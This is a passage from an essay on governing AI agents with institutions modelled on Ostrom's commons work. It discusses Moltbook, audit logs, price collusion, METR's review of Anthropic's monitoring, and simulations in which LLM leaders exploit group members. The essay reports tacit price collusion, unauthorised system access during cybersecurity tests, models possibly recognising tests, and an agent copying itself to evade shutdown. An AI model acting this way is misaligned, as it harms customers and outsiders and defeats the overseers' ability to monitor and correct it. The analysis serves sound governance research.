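Most platforms that agents use are meant mainly for humans. On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, AI agents write the posts, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

Moltbook can influence its users unusually directly because its instructions tell each agent to fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the instructions. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, had an immediate effect. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it a step in the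 checklist. Posts per day fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March. Other events could have contributed to these changes, since the site was new and changing fast, but the pattern suggests that a platform should build its rules into the software rather than rely on requests.

Agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted one another. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of votes on Reddit, a similar site for humans. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, found that agents did actively enforce their communities' norms by objecting in words. Both findings can be true, since an agent can object to a comment without downvoting it. But an objection does not remove a post or limit what its author can do next, so it is at most the mildest of Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

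*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks and labelled 18 percent of them harmful. Most of these fell into a category for manipulative rhetoric, where expert reviewers disagreed with the model most often. The model labelled 1.5 percent of posts malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials. This figure is firmer because a security specialist also reviewed these posts by hand. Two spam campaigns produced thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in a single minute.

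Moltbook also had trouble establishing who was posting. Its test was meant to admit only agents, but people could solve it by hand or with a language model. Within days of the launch, journalists reported that an error had exposed the site's database, including 1.5 million secret keys that agents used to identify themselves. Anyone could take an agent's key and post as that agent. TechRadar reports that Moltbook went offline, fixed the error and reset every key. A platform can thus revoke every identity at once. But the reset did not establish who had written the earlier posts, so Moltbook would have had weak evidence for punishing an agent over one of them.

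### Shared records and circuit breakers

When agents from different companies make a deal, each company usually keeps its own private log. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 100 batteries, but the seller's log shows an order for 1,000. An outsider who sees only these two logs cannot easily tell where the error arose or whether someone changed a log afterwards.

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared audit log for such cases. Every agent has an identity that the other participants can trace to a responsible person or company. Each company signs its own agents' records by attaching a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can verify. The signed records go into the log, where later changes can be detected. An investigator can then follow the battery order from one company to the other and find the step where 100 became 1,000.

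A signature commits a company to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true. To check it, the two companies' records can be compared. They should match, just as the water that Alicante's ditch-riders delivered had to match the scrip they handed in. But the records may also match if both companies profit from the same lie. Even complete records may show only who took part, not who was at fault, because sometimes each agent acts reasonably and the harm comes from their combined actions.

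A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. It can stop a breach in progress, whereas an audit log helps investigators afterwards. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which algorithmic trading may have contributed, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. An operator can similarly limit how many actions its agent takes, how much it spends and how often it uses a tool. A platform can respond in stages, first slowing agents down, then rationing their access and finally pausing the whole system.

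The stages of a circuit breaker resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but a circuit breaker requires no finding of guilt, and a general pause also stops honest agents. Reid and colleagues advise platforms to keep the thresholds secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. Secrecy also makes it harder for a suspended operator to argue that the breaker should not have tripped.

No platform can pause the others when a failure spreads among them. An industry body could organise a joint response, but Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the platforms together to do so. They also found that a company which stopped everyone's business might lack legal protection. Industry bodies have had more success with sharing information. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks pooled patterns of fraud without sharing customers' data.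 This can reveal a fraud ring that moves from bank to bank and looks minor to each one.

### Regulators and governments

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems that companies build on those models. When one company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises the system too. If Meta offered an agent like Muse in Europe, the AI Office would probably supervise it. If a French retailer built an agent on Meta's model, the French authorities would be its main supervisors.

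The Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

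The Act also requires AI systems that deal directly with people to let them know that they are dealing with AI. This duty protects people, not platforms, so it would not by itself require an agent to identify itself to a shop's servers. Ghoroghi notes that regulation aimed at individual systems and their providers does not yet address harm from several agents that each comply with the rules.

In the Perplexity case, US courts applied older federal and state laws to an AI agent. Some states have also passed laws on AI itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set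 up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot overturn a state law without action by a court, Congress or the state.

This division is polycentric, but the state and federal governments disagree about how much the states may do. Courts can settle such conflicts, so they are the kind of central mechanism that Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues had in mind. However, the Perplexity case suggests that courts may spend more than a year on a single product.

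Little enforcement power exists above the national level. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. A channel lets one government warn the other, but it doesn't by itself give either the power to inspect the other's developers, block an agent or fine anyone. The federation of irrigation societies in the Philippines had more power than this, since its joint board could decide when to rebuild the dam and summon the members to work on it.

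### How each layer would handle price collusion

Suppose three companies sell the same headphones in an online marketplace, and each has an AI agent that sets prices to maximise profit. The marketplace's rules forbid collusion. Each agent learns that its rivals match every price cut and often follow a rise. The agents raise their prices from $70 to $90 and keep them there, without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues use a similar example. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms did not use language models.

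If the sellers together sell 10,000 pairs a month at either price, customers pay an extra $200,000 a month. Each operator can read its own agent's reasoning and might find a note that undercutting is unprofitable. The operator could order the agent to lower the price, but it makes more money at the higher one. Each seller benefits from the others' breach, so none has the reason to complain that an irrigator has when a neighbour steals water.

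The developer may supply the model behind all three agents, but it sees separate customers asking for pricing advice. To spot the pattern, it would have to combine their confidential data and know that they compete. The payment network sees genuine customers paying the advertised price, so it has no reason to refuse the payments.

The marketplace is the first layer that sees all three prices move together. It could suspend the agents within minutes. But if it takes a 10 percent commission, it earns another $20,000 a month from the higher price, at least until customers go elsewhere. It could also wrongly suspect collusion, because prices rise together when a shared supplier raises its own. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning and report any sign of collusion. Sellers who report it would give up a profitable arrangement, so the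 marketplace would need to check their logs or plant tests of its own. Reasoning logs also do not always reflect what a model is doing.

An industry body could require members to keep linked records, but these would confirm that the agents never exchanged messages, which would not help convict anyone. A competition authority can demand the sellers' records and impose far larger penalties than the marketplace can. But American and European competition law generally requires some agreement or contact between the sellers, and here the agents only watched one another's prices. If one of the sellers were abroad, the authority might also need another government's help to collect evidence or a fine.

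The marketplace is therefore the layer most likely to stop the collusion quickly, but it earns a commission on the higher prices. A regulator could give it a reason to act by making it liable for collusion it failed to look for. In Laffont's terms, this would make reporting worth more to the marketplace than its share of the gains from silence.

### Where the comparison with shared resources breaks down

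Ostrom's irrigators could not easily take on a new identity after a fine, but an AI agent's owner can copy the agent, rename it or open another account. If a new identity costs less than the sanction, an offender will switch, so the price of a new identity limits how much any sanction can cost him. If the farmer who gains 100 by stealing water could escape his fine by paying 5 for a new name, he would come out ahead by 95 even if the guard caught him every time.

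The same problem weakens graduated sanctions, which depend on a record of past offences. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers who examined Moltbook could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each. If the site warned each account once before punishing it, an average owner could receive 88 warnings without being punished.

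Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tying every agent to a verified person or company, so that a sanction can follow the owner. This requires someone to issue the identities and tell everyone when one is no longer valid. The technical standards exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer for agents on the open internet. Current decentralised systems can't reliably announce that an identity has been cancelled, so they make identities expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

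The right scope for a ban on an agent is not always clear. AI Village is a long-running experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and files. One agent, based on OpenAI's model o3, made up a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent over eight hours each looking for it. The organisers banned o3 after it had spread false information for months, but the ban did not affect anyone using the same model elsewhere. A flaw in a model can also appear in thousands of agents at once, and a platform that judged each agent separately would treat every case as a first offence.

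Agents can also act faster than anyone can hear an appeal. Valencia's water court meets weekly, but at the peak rate of Moltbook's spam campaigns, agents could make 50 million posts in a week. A platform could slow agents down with cooling-off periods, which Reid and colleagues suggest, such as a delay before a large purchase becomes final. These delays give people time to object but remove some of the speed that makes agents useful. Automatic penalties also need a fast appeal, because a seller whose agent is wrongly suspended could lose a week's sales before anyone reads the complaint.

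An agent's user, operator, developer and platform may be in four different countries. The fishers in the Gulf of California had similar trouble with poachers from outside, but the poachers had to bring their boats to the reserve. Reid and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which an agent copies itself to other computers, pays for their use and evades shutdown. No single authority could then stop all the copies. Operators can reduce this risk beforehand by limiting how much an agent can spend and how many copies it can run, or by using a less capable model.

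Finally, the irrigators themselves suffered if the canal ran dry. In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, language models shared resources such as a fishery and a pasture. They received neutral instructions and could have harvested sustainably, but in most rounds they quickly used up the resource. An operator can tell its agent to conserve, but if rival agents keep taking more, the restraint mainly benefits the rivals. A limit that the platform applies to every agent avoids this problem.

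## To whom do the monitors of AI agents answer?

Ostrom wrote that monitors should answer to the appropriators, the people who take from a shared resource. On Valencia's canals, for example, the same farmers take water, go short when others steal it, see the guard at work and vote for the syndic who can dismiss him. With AI agents, different parties hold these roles. An agent takes the resource, its operator profits, other customers go without, and people who have never heard of the service may be harmed. The monitor usually answers to the company that runs it.

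### Who stands in the farmer's place?

Suppose several shopping agents at a resale site like The RealReal keep adding designer bags to their carts, so other buyers can't get them. The site uses an AI monitor to stop this.

The agents are literally the appropriators. They also deal with one another constantly and could easily report a breach, as an irrigator waiting for his turn can. But an agent loses nothing of its own when the bags run out, and its owner could make a hundred copies of it to outvote everyone else. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool and the shopper as the one who accessed the store. Agents may be useful witnesses, but that is a poor reason to make the monitor answer to them.

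Operators are easier to identify, bill and fine, and they would lose business if the site banned all agents. In California, the companies and towns that pumped the groundwater paid most of the watermaster's budget and accepted limits on themselves. But operators can profit together from a lenient monitor, as sellers do when their pricing agents collude. Reid and colleagues exclude cases where the people behind the agents break the agreed rules, but a monitor that answered to the operators would have to handle those cases.

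The buyers who can't get a bag have the most direct reason to want a strict monitor. Unlike Valencia's farmers, they can't watch the monitor work, and they see only that the bag is unavailable. They are also scattered, and an unhappy buyer is more likely to shop elsewhere than to campaign for a better monitor. Some buyers use agents themselves and may want strict rules only for other people's agents.

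Some harm falls on people outside the service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The owners of those systems had no say in how Anthropic monitored the tests. A public regulator could represent the owners, but it would be far from the events and might learn of them only from the company. Ostrom's principle offers little guidance here because her study excluded resources whose users could do major harm to outsiders.

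Whom a monitor should answer to probably depends on who gets hurt when it misses something. Operators and buyers could jointly hire and dismiss a monitor that stops agents from hoarding bags. They have much less reason to pay for one that protects strangers from break-ins, so that monitor should answer at least partly to a public body.

### Sharing the loss or having no stake

Valencia's syndic must farm on the canal he runs, so he suffers if it runs dry. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, by contrast, favours AI overseers that gain nothing from the reward of the agents they watch. It describes probity advisers, outsiders who attend procurement meetings solely to make sure no one arranges a side deal. It also describes "cognitive capture", in which regulators who deal with an industry for years unwittingly adopt its way of thinking. Agencies rotate staff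 to prevent this.

A monitor who shares the loss from breaches has a reason to look for them, but he may go easy on himself and his friends. An outsider has less reason to lie, but he also has less reason to look hard and knows less about the place. If his agency moves him every two years, he may leave just as he learns where people hide things.

Valencia combines the two designs. The syndic has a stake in the canal, but he steps aside when the water court hears a case from it.

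Unlike a farmer who monitors a shared resource, an AI monitor has no crops to lose if it misses a breach. Its developer could instead train it by rewarding correct answers on planted tests, provided it can't recognise the tests. The law could also give the company that runs the monitor a stake by making it compensate people for breaches the monitor misses. This is a conjecture based on human institutions and economic models, and experiments have not established that it works for AI monitors.

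### Rules for a verifier in a building

A monitor that can block actions has more power than one that only reports them, and its mistakes can do more harm. Ghoroghi proposes a constitution for the AI agents in a building, a set of machine-readable rules that bind every agent, whoever developed it. A verifier enforces these rules by using a computer model of the building to check each command before it reaches the equipment. Because the model can be wrong, Ghoroghi treats the verifier as an institution that needs governing too.

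His main example is set in an office building on a summer afternoon. An agent for the electricity grid asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The payment rises with the size of the cut, so the building operator's agent proposes cutting 150 kilowatts and letting the rooms get warmer. The tenants' agent agrees to raise the usual temperature limit from 26°C to 27°C.

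The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C, with a declared error of ±1°C. The true temperature could be as high as 28.5°C, above the absolute ceiling of 28°C, so the verifier blocks the command and gives its reasons. The operator's agent then offers 120 kilowatts and plans to cool the building beforehand. The new prediction is 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier accepts the revised plan 47 seconds after the original request.

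Ghoroghi wants the verifier's error bounds to be public, so others can judge whether a refusal was justified. A permanent log records each proposal, refusal and measured result, and everyone bound by the rules can inspect it. An operator who thinks the verifier was wrong can appeal to an independent audit institution, where people decide the case using the verifier's past accuracy as evidence. If the verifier wrongly blocked a command, the operator receives compensation. Ghoroghi also wants a remedy for people harmed by a command the verifier should have blocked.

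The size of the declared error can determine whether a plan passes. Ghoroghi's figure of 1°C is only illustrative, and he notes that real margins are often larger. With a margin of 1.5°C, the revised plan could reach 28.4°C and would fail too. An operator who earns money from the cuts would therefore prefer to declare a small error, even though the tenants need an accurate figure.

Publishing the error also lets agents work out how close to the limit they can go. The revised plan is only a tenth of a degree below both limits. Ghoroghi warns that agents may exploit the places where the verifier's model is wrong, so a small average error is not enough. Platforms face the same dilemma over whether to publish their circuit breakers' thresholds.

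Ghoroghi also notes that tenants will often be represented by agents they did not commission. In his example, the tenants' agent can trade away one degree of their comfort for compensation without asking them each time. If the landlord chose that agent, he may in effect be negotiating with himself. The 28°C ceiling protects tenants, including those who tolerate heat badly, from the worst results. Raising it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval. But the tenants' consent might come from the same agent, and someone has to choose the initial ceiling. Ghoroghi calls that choice political and leaves the procedures for consent, appeal and exit to future research.

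### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some AI developers run monitors that answer only to them. Anthropic's automated monitors check transcripts of its models' work inside the company, mostly after the fact, and other safeguards block some actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It argues this partly because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of it. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

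Anthropic's risk report raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse.

In October, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's description of its monitors but could not test the monitors themselves. They called their review relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR had received other material as well as the full and redacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot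 Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. Similarly, an inspector could judge a forest safe because the villagers have only hand axes, even if its guards are asleep. That judgment would not hold once the villagers bought chainsaws, and METR's may not hold for more capable models.

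METR found the evidence on misalignment much weaker, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. METR also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and METR could tell them so but could not show them the examples.

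Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests, and understand how it monitors them, better than its researchers believe. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its test results would overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It might eventually have found the set anyway. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no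 other case as serious.

### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can stop publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for a new METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The table compares these terms with two reviews that METR began under earlier arrangements.

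| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published in October | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Study of research speed, published in November | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews with staff | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had |
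| Embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, and has no veto |

The November study shows what can happen when a reviewer sees a lot but can publish little of it. METR spent about 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less to the conclusions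 of METR's earlier pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check but were still the right choice. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This defence is reasonable, but it means the public must trust METR instead of Anthropic unless someone else with the same access checks METR's work.

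METR is currently the only evaluator with the fullest access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, one for evaluators who see less but can publish freely, and one for those who need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. Laffont's model supports giving a second evaluator the same access as METR, because neither could then safely hide a problem that the other might report. This would work less well if both feared that they would lose their access for reporting a problem.

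### Who pays the reviewer, and what if it disagrees?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's standard that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But the companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use, and METR uses the tokens for research as well as evaluations.

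Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to stand aside. These ties are not evidence that METR has softened a finding, and its published criticisms suggest some independence. However, a ban on payments does not affect friendships, which can be harder to give up than money.

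Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A central fund like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors would make it harder for developers to reward lenient evaluators.

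So far, METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the new terms also allow METR to object publicly to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what they cover.

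Publishing an objection does not stop a model's release. The city of Hawthorne kept overpumping despite publicity until a court bound it, and METR has no such court to back its objections. METR could withdraw in protest, but the public would then lose its best-informed outside observer. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners home, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

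### Industry influence over the rules

Governments could make outside review compulsory, but the companies under review also help shape the rules. In the United States, President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police their own safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord in 2026 that commits them to independent evaluation. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators see and which risks they investigate. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry.

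Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin thought the draft had some good provisions but would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. To him, the draft also seemed meant to keep states from blocking one.

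According to thezvi's summary of his reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. But he said Anthropic had supported California's law on advanced AI when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He had also called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases.

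The dispute is evidence of lobbying, which is different from capture, where a regulator comes to serve the company it regulates. A company can lobby for weak rules or strong ones. But if only the developers know how their models and monitors work, lawmakers will find it hard to tell whether a company is proposing a weak rule or a strong one. An evaluator who can publish without the company's permission could help them judge, and a regulator with the power Amodei described could act on the findings.

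## What happens when AI agents choose their own overseers?

If a syndic in Valencia favours his friends, the farmers can vote him out, but they can't move their fields to another canal. An operator that dislikes how one marketplace treats its AI agent can send the agent to another. Agents could also choose an overseer from among themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Exit doesn't require a court ruling or a majority vote, so it looks like an easy way to keep overseers honest.

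In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied when it works for AI agents to choose their own overseers. They built a mathematical model and then ran simulations in which AI agents chose whether to join a group, lead one or stay alone. A leader in their model has wider powers than a monitor because it makes decisions for the group's members. For example, suppose several shops' AI agents share a service that screens their trading partners. The service's total cost is the same however many agents use it, so each pays less in a larger group. But the agent that runs the service could steer the best partners to its own shop.

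### The smallest and largest workable groups

In the model, each group pays a fixed cost of 1 per round, split equally among its members, including the leader. Every member except the leader also pays 0.6 per round for giving up control. An ordinary member of a group of m agents therefore pays 1/m + 0.6, which is 1.1 in a group of two and about 0.93 in a group of three. Since an agent on its own pays 1, three is the smallest group worth joining as an ordinary member.

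The leader can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it in every round. Members can leave only between five-round periods. The game has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, so exploiting one member for a full period brings the leader an average of 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 1.96.

The model assumes that the exploited member then leaves and no one replaces it. The leader's share of the cost rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. At the start of the period, the leader can expect about 95 rounds after it ends. In a group of seven, losing a member adds 1/42 to the leader's cost per round, or 2.26 in total, which is more than the 1.96 it gained. In a group of eight, the total added cost is only 1.70, so exploiting a member leaves the leader better off.

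| Group size | Member's cost per round, if not exploited | Leader's gain from exploiting one member | Leader's loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

As a group grows, its members' costs keep falling, so they prefer larger groups, but each member also matters less to the leader. A leader of all 30 agents would gain by exploiting 23 of them at once, even though those agents would then leave. It would stop at 23 because losing one more would leave fewer than seven agents, including itself.

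More generally, let κ be the fixed cost, ℓ the loss of control, d the leader's gain per round from exploiting a member, δ the chance that the game continues after a round, L the number of locked rounds and α the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves. A group of m is worth joining if m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). The threat of leaving restrains the leader if m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)). With the numbers above, the right-hand side of the second condition is about 48.5, so the condition holds for a group of seven (7 × 6 = 42) but not for a group of eight (8 × 7 = 56).

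If 30 agents all belong to groups of three to seven, they need between five and ten leaders. In Elinor Ostrom's studies of the police, the best number of centres seemed to depend on the task. Here the task is the same for every group, and several centres are needed only because a leader with too many members has too little to lose.

The upper limit on group size depends heavily on how soon members can leave. If the rules lock members in for only one round, the threat of leaving works in groups of up to 16, but if they lock members in for 20 rounds, it works only in groups of up to three. If exploited members leave only half the time, the limit falls from seven to five. If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, the limit is two, so no group is both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

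In an experiment cited by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Carlos Chávez and colleagues found a similar pattern among members of Chilean fisheries. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single group. Without monitoring, they formed many more and much smaller groups.

### Thirty agents in ten simulations

To see whether AI agents would form such groups, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, all based on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. In five simulations, a randomly chosen agent started as everyone's leader. In the other five, all agents started alone and could volunteer to lead. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds.

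Exploited agents always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period. Leaders then decided whether to continue, and the remaining members decided whether to stay. Free agents could volunteer to lead, and the simulation picked one volunteer at random as a new leader. The other free agents joined a leader or stayed alone.

| | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
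| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time spent being exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

At least two groups of workable size coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, and this happened at some point in every simulation. But the count covers only the size of the groups, not how their leaders behaved. Agents moved into larger groups to save on costs, leaders exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again. Some groups reached 14 agents, twice the limit in the model.

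The leaders' share can exceed 100 percent because exploitation moves money from members to leaders. In four of the five simulations that started with one leader, the ordinary members together ended up worse off than if every agent had stayed alone. When the agents started without a leader, members gained in all five runs, though they kept only 8.1 percent of the total. Starting with dispersed power therefore seems to have helped members, but five pairs of simulations are too few to say by how much.

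### Why leaving deterred so little

In the simulations, every exploited member left, so the threat of leaving was certain. But leaders could replace those members, which they couldn't do in the model. Suppose a leader exploits one member of a group of five and gains 1.96. If the place stays empty for the rest of the game, the leader loses about 4.75 on average. If a new member arrives after one period, the leader loses 0.23. The place would have to stay empty for 11 periods to make exploitation unprofitable.

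Replacements were available partly because joining could be worthwhile even under a dishonest leader. In a group of seven, an ordinary member saves about 0.26 per round compared with staying alone and loses 0.4 per round if the leader exploits it. Joining is therefore better on average than staying alone if the chance of exploitation is below 64 percent.

The newcomers also knew little about the leaders they were joining. Agents could see the size of every group, but only the leader and the victim knew when a leader exploited someone, and victims could not warn others. A public record of exploitation, like the Californian watermaster's yearly list, might have made it harder for leaders to fill empty places in their groups.

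An agent that left a group could not rejoin it immediately, but before each later choice it had a 50% chance of regaining that option. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added this rule because permanent bans would have gradually split up a population of only 30 agents, whatever the agents preferred. The amount of exploitation probably depends on this rule, because the leader would have lost more from each departure if former members had been kept away longer.

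### The same power in different hands

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the situations that Luna had faced, without showing it Luna's answers. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 percent of cases and Sol in 99.2 percent. But Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8 percent of 1,988 situations, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where exploitation should bring no net gain if departures are permanent, the rates were 31.5 percent for Sol and 20.8 percent for Luna.

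The models' written explanations suggest a reason. In the 440 situations where Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not, Luna's explanations dealt mostly with future losses if members left, while Sol's dealt mostly with members returning or newcomers replacing them. The explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. But leaders did find replacements in these simulations, so Sol may have been better at recognising that members' threat to leave was weak. If so, a check that restrains one model might stop working when an operator upgrades to a more capable one.

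The two models would have had the same powers and the same number of rivals. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish structural polycentricity (having several independent leaders) from behavioural diversity (leaders acting differently in the same situation). If ten leaders run on one model and exploit their members under the same conditions, a member who leaves one gains little by joining another. The study did not test whether leaders running on the same model decide alike or make the same errors.

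Sol's answers also did not affect what happened next in the simulations. A population of only Sol agents might have behaved differently, for example by staying alone more often because the agents expected exploitation.

### Leaders whom agents elect

Voters can remove a leader without leaving the group, as the citizens in Hurwicz's example could. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 8 or 20 agents that fished from a shared lake for up to six cycles. In the groups with elections, four agents were candidates, instructed to be anything from altruistic to competitive. Before each cycle, the candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner led the discussion and was the only one to see everyone's catch, but could not limit or punish anyone.

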